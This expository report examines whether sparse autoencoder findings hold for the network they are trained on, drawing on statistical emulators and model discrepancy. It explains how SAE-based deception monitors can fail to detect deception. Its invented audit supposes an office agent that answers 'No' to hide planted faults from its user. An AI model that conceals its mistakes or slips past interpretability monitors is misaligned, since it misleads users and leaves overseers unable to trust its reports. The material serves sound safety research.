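# How far findings from sparse autoencoders hold for the underlying network

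## What a sparse autoencoder is and why its findings may not hold for the network

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model of the kind behind a chatbot. It rewrites that activity as a short list of components, and people can often name a component by looking at the text that activates it. Researchers use these components to draw conclusions about the larger network. But the components belong to the SAE, which reproduces the network's activity only approximately, so a conclusion can be true of the SAE and false of the network. Statisticians have the same problem with emulators, which are fast approximations of slow computer models, and they call the systematic part of the mismatch "discrepancy".

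### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector called the activation, often several thousand numbers long. Researchers often take this vector from the residual stream, a running total that each layer takes as input and adds its output to.

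A neuron is one number in a layer's output. Studying neurons one at a time mostly fails in language models because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that may respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here means a property that the network itself represents or uses. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in a tiny network with five features to store in only two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network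 stored four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Features stored along nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other, because when one is active, its neighbours appear slightly active too. If features are rare, few are active at once, so there is little interference. With this arrangement, each neuron contributes to many feature directions, which is why it looks polysemantic.

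This account is less settled for large models than its popularity suggests. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis. It cites work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own, and it lists representations that do not behave like single directions. An SAE assumes that a network represents features as directions that add up, so some of the uncertainty in its findings is present before the SAE is trained.

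### How an SAE encodes and decodes

If an activation really is the sum of a few directions out of a large stock, one can try to recover the stock from many examples. An SAE does this in two steps. The encoder turns the activation $x$, a vector of $n$ numbers, into a much longer vector $f(x)$ of $M$ numbers, nearly all of them zero. The decoder turns $f(x)$ back into an approximation of $x$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

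$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each of the $M$ units is a latent. Its entry in $f(x)$ is its activation strength, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder direction. The columns together form the dictionary. The function $\sigma$ sets negative entries to zero and, in some designs, small positive ones too. Dictionaries are large. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues released SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models with about 16,000 to about a million latents each (*Gemma Scope*, 2024), and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4 (*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025).

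Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small. In the standard version the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the strengths of all the latents, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for fewer active latents. Gao and colleagues describe how this penalty also pulls every strength towards zero, including those of latents that ought to be active. Their alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $f(x)$. Lieberum and colleagues used JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold and penalises the number of active latents instead of their strengths. That number, averaged over many activations, is the usual measure of sparsity, called L0.

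All these recipes reward closeness to $x$ and a short list. The loss does not measure what a latent means to a human reader, and it usually does not measure what the network goes on to do with $x$. In one exception, *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) gave a few of their SAEs a further round of training that also penalises changes in the language model's predictions.

### An example in three dimensions

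Take an activation with only three numbers, $x = (3, 2, 2)$, and an SAE with four latents and a TopK rule with $k = 2$. Let all biases be zero and let the encoder use the same four directions as the decoder, so that a latent's score is the dot product of $x$ with its direction. (Trained encoders and decoders usually differ somewhat. The simplification keeps the arithmetic short.)

| Latent | Direction | Score | Strength after TopK |
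|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 1.2 | 0 |
| 4 | (−1, 0, 0) | −3.0 | 0 |

The decoder adds up what is left:

$$\hat{x} = 3.4 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2.0 \times (0, 0, 1) = (2.04, 2.72, 2)$$

Subtracting this from $x$ gives the reconstruction error vector, $(0.96, -0.72, 0)$, whose squared length is 1.44.

That vector is exactly 1.2 times the direction of latent 3. The dictionary contained the right direction, but the TopK rule set that latent to zero. A penalty on the number of active latents can do the same. Keeping latent 3 adds $\lambda$ to the penalty and reduces the squared error by 1.44, so the loss is lower without it whenever $\lambda$ is above 1.44. Errors in real SAEs are messier, but one should not assume that they are random noise, because they may include something the network represented and the SAE left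 out.

### Latents, features and two measures of fit

The arithmetic doesn't show whether the network uses the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), so this report distinguishes a latent, which is a unit of the SAE, from a feature, which is a property of the network. That a latent matches a feature is always a hypothesis. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) makes the same distinction, defining a latent as a learned direction that may encode a feature. The glossary of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) also assigns latents to the SAE rather than to the data. But *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) uses "feature" for the SAE's own units, as did much of the early literature, so a reader of "we found a feature for deception" has to work out whether it refers to a unit of the SAE or a property of the network.

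Researchers measure fit in two main ways. One compares vectors. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the mean squared reconstruction error divided by the total variance of the activations:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i \|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|_2^2}{\sum_i \|x_i - \bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the SAE does no better than outputting $\bar{x}$ every time. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) notes that the FVU can exceed 1, which happens when the SAE does worse than the average. The $x$ above has a squared length of 17, and its error has a squared length of 1.44. If those values were typical and activations averaged zero, the FVU would be 1.44/17, or about 0.085.

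That is respectable by the standards of published SAEs. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) reports values between 0.01 and 0.18 across the layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, with the best reconstruction in the late layers. *SharedSAE* (2026) reports an average of 0.40 for an SAE on an image generator, which leaves two fifths of the variance unexplained. Separate SAEs for each part of the generator did worse, at 0.49. The main weakness of FVU is that it treats every direction alike, whether or not the network uses it.

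The other measure is based on the network's output. One runs the network up to the chosen layer, replaces the activation with its reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and runs the remaining layers on that. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) formally defines the resulting spliced model as a proxy for the original. The usual score is the rise in the model's prediction loss. When Gao and colleagues spliced their 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4, the reconstruction lost enough of what GPT-4 uses to raise the loss to the level one would expect from a model with a tenth of GPT-4's training compute.

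A related tool, the transcoder, learns to predict the output of one of the network's sublayers from that sublayer's input, using a sparse list of latents. It therefore approximates the sublayer's computation, whereas an SAE approximates an activation.

### From a published sentence to the network

A developer might conclude that a model does not deceive its users because its latent for deception stayed inactive throughout testing. That conclusion depends on four assumptions, any of which could be wrong. The label has to fit the latent, the latents have to capture the activation, the captured part has to be what drives the model's behaviour, and the tested inputs have to resemble those in deployment.

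Another language model usually writes the labels. Peng and colleagues describe the basic procedure, in which researchers show the labelling model some texts on which the latent is strong and some on which it is weak, and ask what the first group has in common. This yields labels such as "Arabic text" or "citations in scientific papers". Some labels are too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which a label covering every use of "stop" still scored well on an automated test.

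A latent that misses cases is worse for a claim of absence, because a deception latent with such gaps could stay inactive while the model deceives. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a latent that seems to mark tokens starting with S but stays inactive on "short", a word the model can spell. When the researchers set latents to zero, a different latent, specific to "short", had a far larger effect than any other. It had absorbed the information about the first letter. Bolik and colleagues found something similar when they added adjectives to 200 nouns. Latents that were active on the bare noun became inactive once the description was more specific, even though the noun still applied, as in "yellow shovel".

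Even a perfect label describes only what the SAE reconstructs. If the trace of deception lies in the reconstruction error, as the contribution of latent 3 did in the example, no latent will show it. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee accurate labels either. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible activation, but it would have no structure worth interpreting.

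Splicing in an SAE can change a network's behaviour even when the FVU is low. Suppose a later layer in the example depends entirely on the direction (0.8, −0.6, 0). It receives 1.2 in the original network and 0 in the spliced model, at an FVU of 0.085. Measurements on real models also show that reconstruction error and the damage from splicing can vary separately. Lieberum and colleagues found roughly the same FVU wherever in a layer they placed their SAEs, but splicing did consistently more damage in the residual stream. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) doubled the target number of active latents from 80 to 160 in SAEs for the language model Qwen3-1.7B. The explained variance hardly changed, but the spliced model's predictions generally improved. Even a spliced model that behaves just like the original may compute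 its output differently, since, as Barez and colleagues stress, two networks can give the same output through different internal algorithms.

Lieberum and colleagues and He and colleagues both scored their SAEs mainly on text from the same distribution as the training text. This is a sensible way to compare SAEs, but it doesn't show how well they work when users write in slang or try to trick the model. Latents may respond unreliably to unfamiliar inputs, and Barez and colleagues add that a monitor gives no warning when its latents stop tracking their concepts.

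A good score on one link therefore establishes nothing about the others. The closest to an exception comes from Gao and colleagues, who report that reconstruction error and the spliced model's loss rose and fell together when they held sparsity fixed and varied only the size of the SAE. This helps in ranking SAEs within one family, but an FVU still does not measure behaviour, and the finding has no bearing on labels or deployment.

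### Who relies on such findings

Google DeepMind (2025) released its second collection of SAEs in the hope that researchers would use them to audit and debug AI agents and to develop remedies for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), hallucinations and sycophancy. Laboratories also use SAEs in their own safety evaluations, some of which they publish in safety reports. Social scientists have used SAEs to look for what makes people click on a headline or what marks a speech in Congress as partisan, and Peng and colleagues propose similar searches in health research. They argue that SAEs are most useful for finding concepts nobody had thought to look for, and concede that simpler methods have often been better at detecting concepts known in advance.

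An overstated finding does much more harm in some of these uses than in others. A social scientist who gets a false lead from an SAE can test it on fresh headlines without the SAE, and loses only some time. A safety team may have no such check. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that inspects the 1,000 latents most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that contributes to deception, and concludes that the model has become safer, although latents with harmless-looking labels could be causing deception. If the developer relies on that conclusion when deciding to release the model, it releases the fault too and has less reason to keep looking for it.

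## What statisticians know about learning from an imperfect stand-in

People in older fields face much the same problem as that safety team. Nuclear engineers assess reactor safety partly from computer simulations, because cost and risk limit what they can test on a real reactor. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (Collins, Huerta and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and others from climate science and aircraft design. In each case people draw conclusions about a real system from something that only resembles it. Statisticians have worked on such problems since the 1980s. They have found that a model can predict well and still give wrong values for the quantities inside it, which matters a great deal for SAEs.

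### Simulators, emulators and reality

*Bayesian Analysis of Computer Code Outputs* (O'Hagan, 2004) defines a simulator as a mathematical model of a real process together with the program that runs it. Many simulators are slow, and a thorough study of which inputs matter can take millions of runs. At one second per run, a million runs take 11.5 days. Statisticians therefore run the simulator at a limited number of chosen inputs and fit a fast approximation, called an emulator, to the results.

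In O'Hagan's sense, an emulator gives a probability distribution for the simulator's output at every input, rather than just an approximate value. He requires the distribution to match the known output with no uncertainty at inputs where the simulator has already run. At all other inputs, he requires a plausible central estimate and a realistic spread. Researchers can check the spread by running the simulator at new inputs and seeing whether the outputs are consistent with the emulator's distributions.

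The usual choice is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions that favours smooth ones. O'Hagan illustrates it with the function x + 3 sin(x/2). Two training points leave a wide band of uncertainty between them, and five shrink it to almost nothing, but the band widens quickly beyond the outermost points. O'Hagan reports that neural networks fitted to simulator runs typically fail the second requirement because they understate the uncertainty between training points.

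An emulator differs from the real system because of emulator error, the gap between the emulator and the simulator, and discrepancy, the gap between the simulator and reality. More runs of the simulator reduce only the emulator error. *Why Model Discrepancy?*, a page in the documentation for the mogp-emulator software, attributes discrepancy to simplified physics, processes nobody knew to include, approximate solutions of the equations, and uncertain starting conditions.

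The standard way to write this down comes from Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*:

$$z_i = \eta(x_i, \theta) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $z_i$ is an observation of the real system under conditions $x_i$, $\eta$ is the simulator with unknown parameters $\theta$, $\delta$ is the discrepancy and $\varepsilon_i$ is measurement noise. Learning $\theta$ from the observations is called calibration. If the simulator is slow, an emulator replaces $\eta$ and adds its own error.

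In a 2001 paper quoted in UQ4Covid's *Uncertainty quantification (UQ) glossary*, Kennedy and O'Hagan defined discrepancy as the difference between the average real outcome and the simulator's output at the true parameter values. But they saw that if no parameter values make the simulator perfect, the true values can't be identified as the ones that do, and asked, "so how can we define true values for the uncertain input parameters?"

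Keeping the two gaps apart matters in practice. Kennedy and O'Hagan recommended fitting the emulator, the discrepancy and the parameters together, using both simulator runs and real observations. The textbook chapter *Calibration and Sensitivity* warns that a poor emulator can then go unnoticed, because the discrepancy term and a far-off parameter value compensate for its errors. It describes work by Liu, Bayarri and Berger in which real-world data pulled emulators fitted this way away from the simulators they were meant to imitate. Their remedy was to fit the emulator to simulator runs alone before bringing in the observations.

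### The simple machine

O'Hagan (2014), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, shows what goes wrong when one leaves the discrepancy out. His example, which he studied at length with Jenný Brynjarsdóttir in a 2014 paper, is a machine that turns effort $x$ into work. The simulator has one parameter, the efficiency $\beta$, and ignores friction:

$$\eta(x, \beta) = \beta x$$

The real machine loses more to friction the harder it works:

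$$\zeta(x) = \frac{0.65\,x}{1 + 0.05\,x}$$

The true efficiency, 0.65, is the rate at which the machine converts effort into work when effort is so low that friction hardly matters. O'Hagan generated noisy observations of the real machine and estimated $\beta$ as if the simulator were perfect, which means fitting a straight line through the origin. The table gives his estimates, with standard deviations in brackets, for observations over three ranges of effort.

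| Observations | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Infinitely many | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

In the middle column, the estimate barely moves as observations are added, but its stated uncertainty keeps shrinking. The true value is three standard deviations from the estimate with 11 observations and more than six with 91. Infinite data would give complete certainty about the wrong value, 0.565. One entry in the table, the 0.656 from 31 observations at low effort, is about right, but only by luck, since the estimate fell back to 0.611 with 91 observations.

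The limiting value also depends on where the observations lie. The real machine delivers 0.59 units of work per unit of effort at an effort of 2 but only 0.50 at an effort of 6, so a straight line fitted at high effort is flatter. Each of the three limits fits its range best, but none equals the machine's efficiency.

O'Hagan's other example is a two-parameter simulator of an object that warms up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. The simulator wrongly assumes that the cooling is exponential. He fitted it separately to 91 observations from each of three time ranges. The range that ran longest gave the best estimate of the peak temperature, 11.85 against a true 12.17, but the worst estimate of the initial heating rate, 12.77 against a true 10. The range that stopped earliest gave a much better heating rate, 10.57, but its peak of 19.42 was far too high. So the accuracy of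 an output doesn't measure how close the parameters are to the truth.

### What a discrepancy term repairs

The obvious remedy is to put $\delta$ back into the equation. Kennedy and O'Hagan gave it a Gaussian process prior centred on zero, which in effect assumes that the simulator's error is smooth and its direction unknown.

Adding a discrepancy term fixes interpolation, meaning prediction within the range of the data. At an effort of 1.5, the real machine produces 0.907 units of work, while the straight line with $\beta = 0.565$ gives 0.848, and more data would not close that gap. With the discrepancy term, the prediction at 1.5 is sound and improves as data accumulate, because the flexible term learns whatever the straight line misses. According to mogp-emulator, someone who assumes a simulator is perfect may reject a useful one because it doesn't match the data exactly. Allowing for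 discrepancy can also prevent this.

The discrepancy term represents the uncertainty better, but the estimate of the physical parameter is still wrong. O'Hagan found that the parameter's distribution became much broader and no longer tightened around a false value, but it still missed the true value of 0.65, and more data didn't help. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (Li and Xiong, 2022) gives the estimates from the 2014 study as 0.535 with 31 observations and 0.533 with 61. Both are further from the truth than the 0.57 that O'Hagan got over nearly the same range by ignoring friction.

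Extrapolation also remains a problem, because there are no data outside the observed range from which to learn $\delta$, and the prediction gradually falls back on the bare simulator. When the data stopped at an effort of 4, O'Hagan judged the predictions at 6 acceptable, though with wide intervals, and found that they got worse further out. Knowing the true efficiency would not be enough to predict well there, because one also needs to know how friction behaves at those efforts. At an effort of 6, the real machine produces 3.0 units of work, while the frictionless simulator predicts 3.39 with the wrong efficiency of 0.565 and 3.9 with the right one.

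### Why more data cannot settle the parameter

The reason takes two lines. Write $r(x)$ for reality, choose any parameter value $\theta$ at all, and define

$$\delta_\theta(x) = r(x) - \eta(x, \theta)$$

$$\text{Then}\quad \eta(x, \theta) + \delta_\theta(x) = r(x) \quad \text{for every } x$$

Every value of $\theta$ fits perfectly once one pairs it with a suitable discrepancy. Statisticians say that the parameter is not identifiable, or that parameter and discrepancy are confounded. For the simple machine, the true efficiency of 0.65 and an arbitrary wrong one of 0.5 do equally well:

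| Effort | Real output | Discrepancy if β = 0.65 | Discrepancy if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.619 | −0.031 | 0.119 |
| 2 | 1.182 | −0.118 | 0.182 |
| 4 | 2.167 | −0.433 | 0.167 |

Even someone who knew the real output at every possible effort, without any noise, could not tell which of the two efficiencies was the real one. Observations determine only the sum of the simulator's output and the discrepancy. How that sum divides depends on prior assumptions, and Collins and colleagues note that their influence can persist however much data one collects. Judging from the table, the standard prior may have done so badly because it favours small discrepancies, and over this range the wrong efficiency needs smaller ones on the whole than the right efficiency does.

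Better assumptions help a lot. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan added basic engineering knowledge about friction: there is no loss at zero effort ($\delta(0) = 0$), the loss starts from a slope of zero ($\delta'(0) = 0$), and output falls further below the ideal as effort rises (imposed as $\delta'(x) < 0$ at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5). From the same data, the estimates rose to 0.641 for 31 observations and 0.638 for 61.

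Li and Xiong object that such precise conditions on the slope of a discrepancy are hard to obtain. They propose a weaker assumption, which fixes only the average of the discrepancy at the true parameter over some range. Setting that average to zero over the whole range gives an estimate of 0.574. Setting it to zero only at low effort, where the straight line is nearly right, gives 0.629, and using the correct average gives 0.650. They apply the same method to a falling ball, with a simulator that leaves out air resistance. The best-fitting value of gravitational acceleration is 7.41 when the true value is 10. Assuming an average discrepancy of zero over the whole fall moves the estimate to 7.755, and assuming it over just the first half moves it to 8.941. The method improves the estimates, but they still depend on which assumption is made.

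Statisticians were still working on the problem in late 2026. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, tested a more flexible version on an artificial system whose parameter could lie anywhere between 1.5 and 3.5. Kennedy and O'Hagan's method was off by about 0.5 in a typical run, both with 11 observations and with 61. The new method was off by about 0.01, but the test favoured it, because the average discrepancy at the true parameter was zero, as the method assumes by default. They also applied it to mirrors for chip-making machines, where it predicted behaviour at temperatures far above those in the data. Good extrapolation from an imperfect model is therefore possible when the assumptions fit the case.

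### SAEs as emulators

The vocabulary carries over to SAEs fairly directly.

| Computer models | Sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|
| Reality | The network in deployment |
| Simulator | The network as researchers run and test it |
| Emulator | The SAE |
| Emulator error | Reconstruction error, and the change in behaviour after splicing |
| Discrepancy | The difference between the network under test and in deployment |
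| Physical parameter | A latent, taken to mean what its label says |

The discrepancy here comes from users who write things the researchers never tried, and from whatever surrounds the network in use, such as tools, filters and long instructions. It doesn't come from wrong equations, because a deployed network usually has the same weights as the one the researchers studied. Separating this discrepancy from emulator error is as useful here as it is in engineering. Suppose a deception latent stays inactive while a deployed model deceives someone. The latent may never have captured deception in this network, or it may have done so on the test inputs but fail on the new ones. These faults need different repairs, and the final failure alone doesn't show which one is present. The advice from Liu, Bayarri and Berger suggests comparing the SAE with the network before considering deployment.

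The last row of the table is the least exact, because in statistics the physical parameters belong to the simulator, whereas latents belong to the SAE. The lesson of the simple machine therefore applies one level down, to the step from SAE to network, where the SAE is the simplified model with adjustable parts and the network's activations are the reality it has to match.

Latents resemble physical parameters because of how people use them. O'Hagan distinguishes physical parameters from tuning parameters, which modelers adjust until the model fits and whose true values don't interest them. If people wanted only accurate reconstructions from an SAE, its latents would be tuning parameters and a low FVU would be enough. But someone who reads a latent as "the model is representing deception" also wants to know what it truly means.

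The two-line argument then goes through almost unchanged. Take any dictionary $D$ whatever, including a random one, and let $e_D(x)$ be its reconstruction error:

$$e_D(x) = x - \hat{x}_D(x)$$

$$\text{Then}\quad \hat{x}_D(x) + e_D(x) = x \quad \text{for every activation } x$$

If one adds the error vector back after splicing, the network behaves exactly as before, however good or bad the dictionary is. The unchanged behavior is therefore no evidence that the latents match anything.

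Training searches for a dictionary that gives a small error with few active latents. This sparsity requirement is a strong prior assumption, much like the engineer's knowledge of friction. A random dictionary would reconstruct very poorly under the same limit on active latents, so SAE researchers are better off than someone who knows only that the discrepancy is smooth. How much better off depends on whether the network's features are sparse directions that add up, which is still a hypothesis for large models. If it is only roughly true, the dictionary with the lowest loss may be the best fit under a slightly wrong model, as 7.41 was for gravity. We would also expect the best dictionary to change with the training text, as the best-fitting efficiency changed with the range of effort.

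The friction example suggests that it would also help to know how SAEs err. We already know some of this. An SAE trained with a penalty on latents' strengths tends to understate how strongly something is present, and general latents miss cases that more specific ones absorb. Like the engineer's condition that friction can only reduce output, these facts give the direction of an error but not its size.

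### Where the comparison breaks down

People build emulators because simulators are slow. A single run can take anywhere from minutes to months, according to O'Hagan's *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (2016). An SAE saves no time, since the network has to run before there is an activation to encode. People use SAEs to make the network easier to read. Because the original activation is available, anyone with access to the network can compute the reconstruction error exactly for any input. Much of the statistics of emulation deals with predicting what the simulator would have done, but with an SAE that uncertainty remains only for inputs nobody has run.

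This advantage is smaller than it seems when the question is what a latent means. In the identifiability argument, the observer had unlimited, noise-free knowledge of reality and still couldn't determine the parameter. SAE researchers are nearly in that position because they can collect as many exact activations as they can store, so more activations won't settle what a latent means either.

Intervention may help more. Usually nobody can set or measure physical parameters directly in the real system. If an engineer could switch off friction in the simple machine, a single accurate measurement would give 0.65, free of confounding. Researchers can do something like this to a network by removing a direction from an activation, or adding more of it, and watching the output. Few users of climate models have had such an opportunity, and this is the strongest reason to think that SAE research can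 do better than the statistics of computer models would suggest. But the experiment has to be on the network itself. Changing a latent in the spliced model and watching that model's output tests only the stand-in, just as changing the efficiency setting in the frictionless simulator does.

SAEs are worse off in other respects. An ordinary SAE outputs a single reconstruction, not a predictive distribution, so it gives no estimate of how far off that reconstruction might be. It fails even the first of O'Hagan's requirements, because it doesn't exactly reproduce the activations it was trained on. The FVU gives an average error over many activations, but a safety team needs something closer to the probability that the network represents deception on a particular input when the deception latent is inactive. An SAE doesn't provide that probability, so researchers have to estimate it separately.

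In methods that Collins and colleagues review, statisticians approximate a simulator's very large output, such as a temperature map, as a sum of a few fixed patterns and emulate the strength of each. They then add the uncertainty in the emulated strengths to the uncertainty from whatever the patterns leave out. An SAE also approximates a large vector as a sum of a few directions, each with its own strength, so its error divides in a similar way. Some of the error comes from an encoder that assigns the wrong strengths, and the rest comes from the limit on how many latents can be active. In the earlier example with the activation (3, 2, 2), all of the error came from that limit.

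Any distribution obtained like this would need checking, because proper emulators are often overconfident too. Collins and colleagues compared eight of them on an artificial simulator with 12 inputs and 15 outputs. Each emulator produced regions meant to contain 95% of the outputs held back for testing, but the regions from seven of them tended to contain less than that. The exception was a plain linear model included as a baseline. The review excludes neural-network emulators on the grounds that their uncertainty estimates are often less reliable.

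Gaussian processes also rely on smoothness, the assumption that nearby inputs give similar outputs. This lets statisticians estimate outputs for inputs between the ones they tried. Closeness is much harder to define for prompts, and a one-word change, such as adding "not", can change what a language model does. Success on 10,000 test prompts is therefore weaker evidence about the next prompt than success on 10,000 runs would be for a smooth simulator with a handful of inputs.

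Emulators and SAEs differ most in what people use them to claim. The emulators in the review learn only from the simulator's inputs and outputs. Nobody supposes that the inside of a Gaussian process resembles the inside of a climate model, so checking the emulator's outputs is a complete test. Claims based on SAEs are often about the inside of the network, and checking outputs tests only part of such a claim.

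Physical parameters come closer, but a parameter like gravitational acceleration is defined before anyone writes a simulator. A latent comes out of training with no definition, and someone labels it afterwards. O'Hagan met a mild form of this problem in his heating example. One parameter sets the rate of exponential cooling, but the real object doesn't cool exponentially, so the parameter corresponded to nothing in reality. He had to choose a definition, based on the slope of the curve at a particular point, before he could say that the true value was 0.413 and that an estimate was wrong. For most latents nobody has chosen a definition, so there is not yet a true value to check the label against.

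## Stating exactly what is claimed about the network

Choosing that definition means naming an estimand, which *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes as a quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly. For a claim based on an SAE, the estimand has to specify the inputs it averages over and, if the claim is causal, the exact change made to the network. Two teams that both write "the model has a deception feature" may have different estimands in mind, so their results can disagree without either being wrong.

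### A hypothetical audit

Later sections reuse this invented example. A safety team is auditing a language model that works as an office agent, booking travel and updating records. The team has an SAE for one layer, and an automatic labeller has labelled one of its latents "concealment". The team prepares 500 test transcripts, in each of which the agent finishes a task and the user asks, "Did anything go wrong?" The team has planted a fault in 250 of them, and each fault shows up in the agent's log. The agent answers "No" in 50 of these 250 transcripts, which the team counts as concealment. The team measures the latent's activation at the token just before the answer.

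| | Latent active | Latent inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent denied a planted fault | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| All other transcripts | 20 | 430 | 450 |

The team then runs the spliced model twice on the 60 transcripts where the latent is active, once unchanged and once with the latent ablated (set to zero). Ablation lowers the log-odds of "No" against "Yes" by 0.9 on average. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. If these were the only possible answers, a drop of 0.9 would turn an 80% chance of "No" into about 62%.

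The team sums this up in its draft report: "The model has a concealment feature that makes it hide its mistakes, and in 88% of our tests it was hiding nothing."

### Five kinds of claim

That sentence combines several claims that need different evidence. Joshi and colleagues sort evidence using Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The lowest rung is association, which researchers can learn by observing. The next is intervention, which requires changing something. The highest is counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened on a particular occasion if something had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't establish a claim on a higher one. If activations predict whether a model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable from them. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, researchers have also learned the effect of that replacement on the prompts they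 tried. But this doesn't show that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, since other parts of the network may produce refusals too.

The table applies this to the claims people usually draw from SAEs. Every estimand in it also needs a stated set of inputs.

| Claim | Estimand | Main errors that threaten it |
|---|---|---|
| The network represents concealment | How accurately one can tell concealing transcripts from otherwise similar ones using the network's activations | Wrong label; a related concept that occurs alongside; information already plain in the input text |
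| Concealment is absent | How often the network represents concealment while the latent is inactive | Cases absorbed by other latents; content in the reconstruction error; other layers; unfamiliar inputs |
| The network uses concealment to produce its answer | Average change in the answer after removing the network's own representation of concealment, where it is present | A direction that mixes concepts; backup pathways; testing only the spliced model |
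| Changing it changes behaviour | Average change in a stated output after adding or removing a stated amount of a stated direction | Side effects on other concepts; unnatural activations; unrepresentative prompts |
| The latent works as a detector | Share of concealing transcripts it catches, and share of the others it flags, at a stated threshold | Too few examples; wrongly classified examples; different inputs in deployment |

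"Represents" is the most ambiguous word here. In the weak sense used in the table, it means only that the information can be read from the network. Many readers will take it to mean that the network uses the information. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Elazar and colleagues, who found that how easily a property can be read from a network is not correlated with how much the network's task depends on it.

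Adding a direction can also change the network's behaviour even if the network doesn't normally use that direction to produce the behaviour. For example, adding the concealment direction to the activations on an honest transcript might make the agent lie even if its ordinary lies come about in some other way. Successful steering shows that the direction can affect behaviour, but it may do so by changing several concepts at once.

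The detector claim is the most modest, because it doesn't require the latent to match any feature. But it depends heavily on the inputs. In the audit, the latent catches 80% of concealing transcripts and flags 4.4% of the others, and two thirds of its alarms are real. If the agent conceals something in only one of every 1,000 transcripts in deployment, fewer than 2% of alarms would be real at the same two rates.

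Researchers often word their claims more strongly than their methods allow. In a pilot study by Joshi and colleagues, language models annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, and people checked some of the annotations. Of the claims that could be scored, 53.5% were open to a stronger causal reading than the method supported. For instance, a paper might say that a model "encodes" something that was only shown to be decodable. The figure fell to 47% after excluding gaps that rested only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit". The annotating models agreed with each other only moderately, and because the study measured wording, it isn't evidence that the findings are wrong.

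### An explanation as a surrogate

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has problems similar to those shown by a 2009 neuroscience study. In that study, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures. They had run so many statistical tests, without correcting for the number, that some were bound to find an effect by chance. The paper proposes treating every explanation of a network as a statistical estimate.

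On this view an explanation is a surrogate, a simpler model that people use to answer questions about the network. Judging it takes three choices. One is a distribution $\mu$ over the questions it should answer. Another is the class $\mathcal{E}$ of admissible explanations, such as sparse dictionaries of a certain size. The last is a discrepancy measure $D$, which scores how far an answer is from the truth. (This is a distance between two answers, not the systematic error that statisticians mean by the word.) The risk of an explanation $e$ is its average error:

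$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big)\right]$$

Here $\mathfrak{C}$ is the network together with the inputs for the behaviour being studied, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the true answer to question $q$, and $S_e(q)$ is the answer obtained from explanation $e$. The best explanation is the member of $\mathcal{E}$ with the lowest risk.

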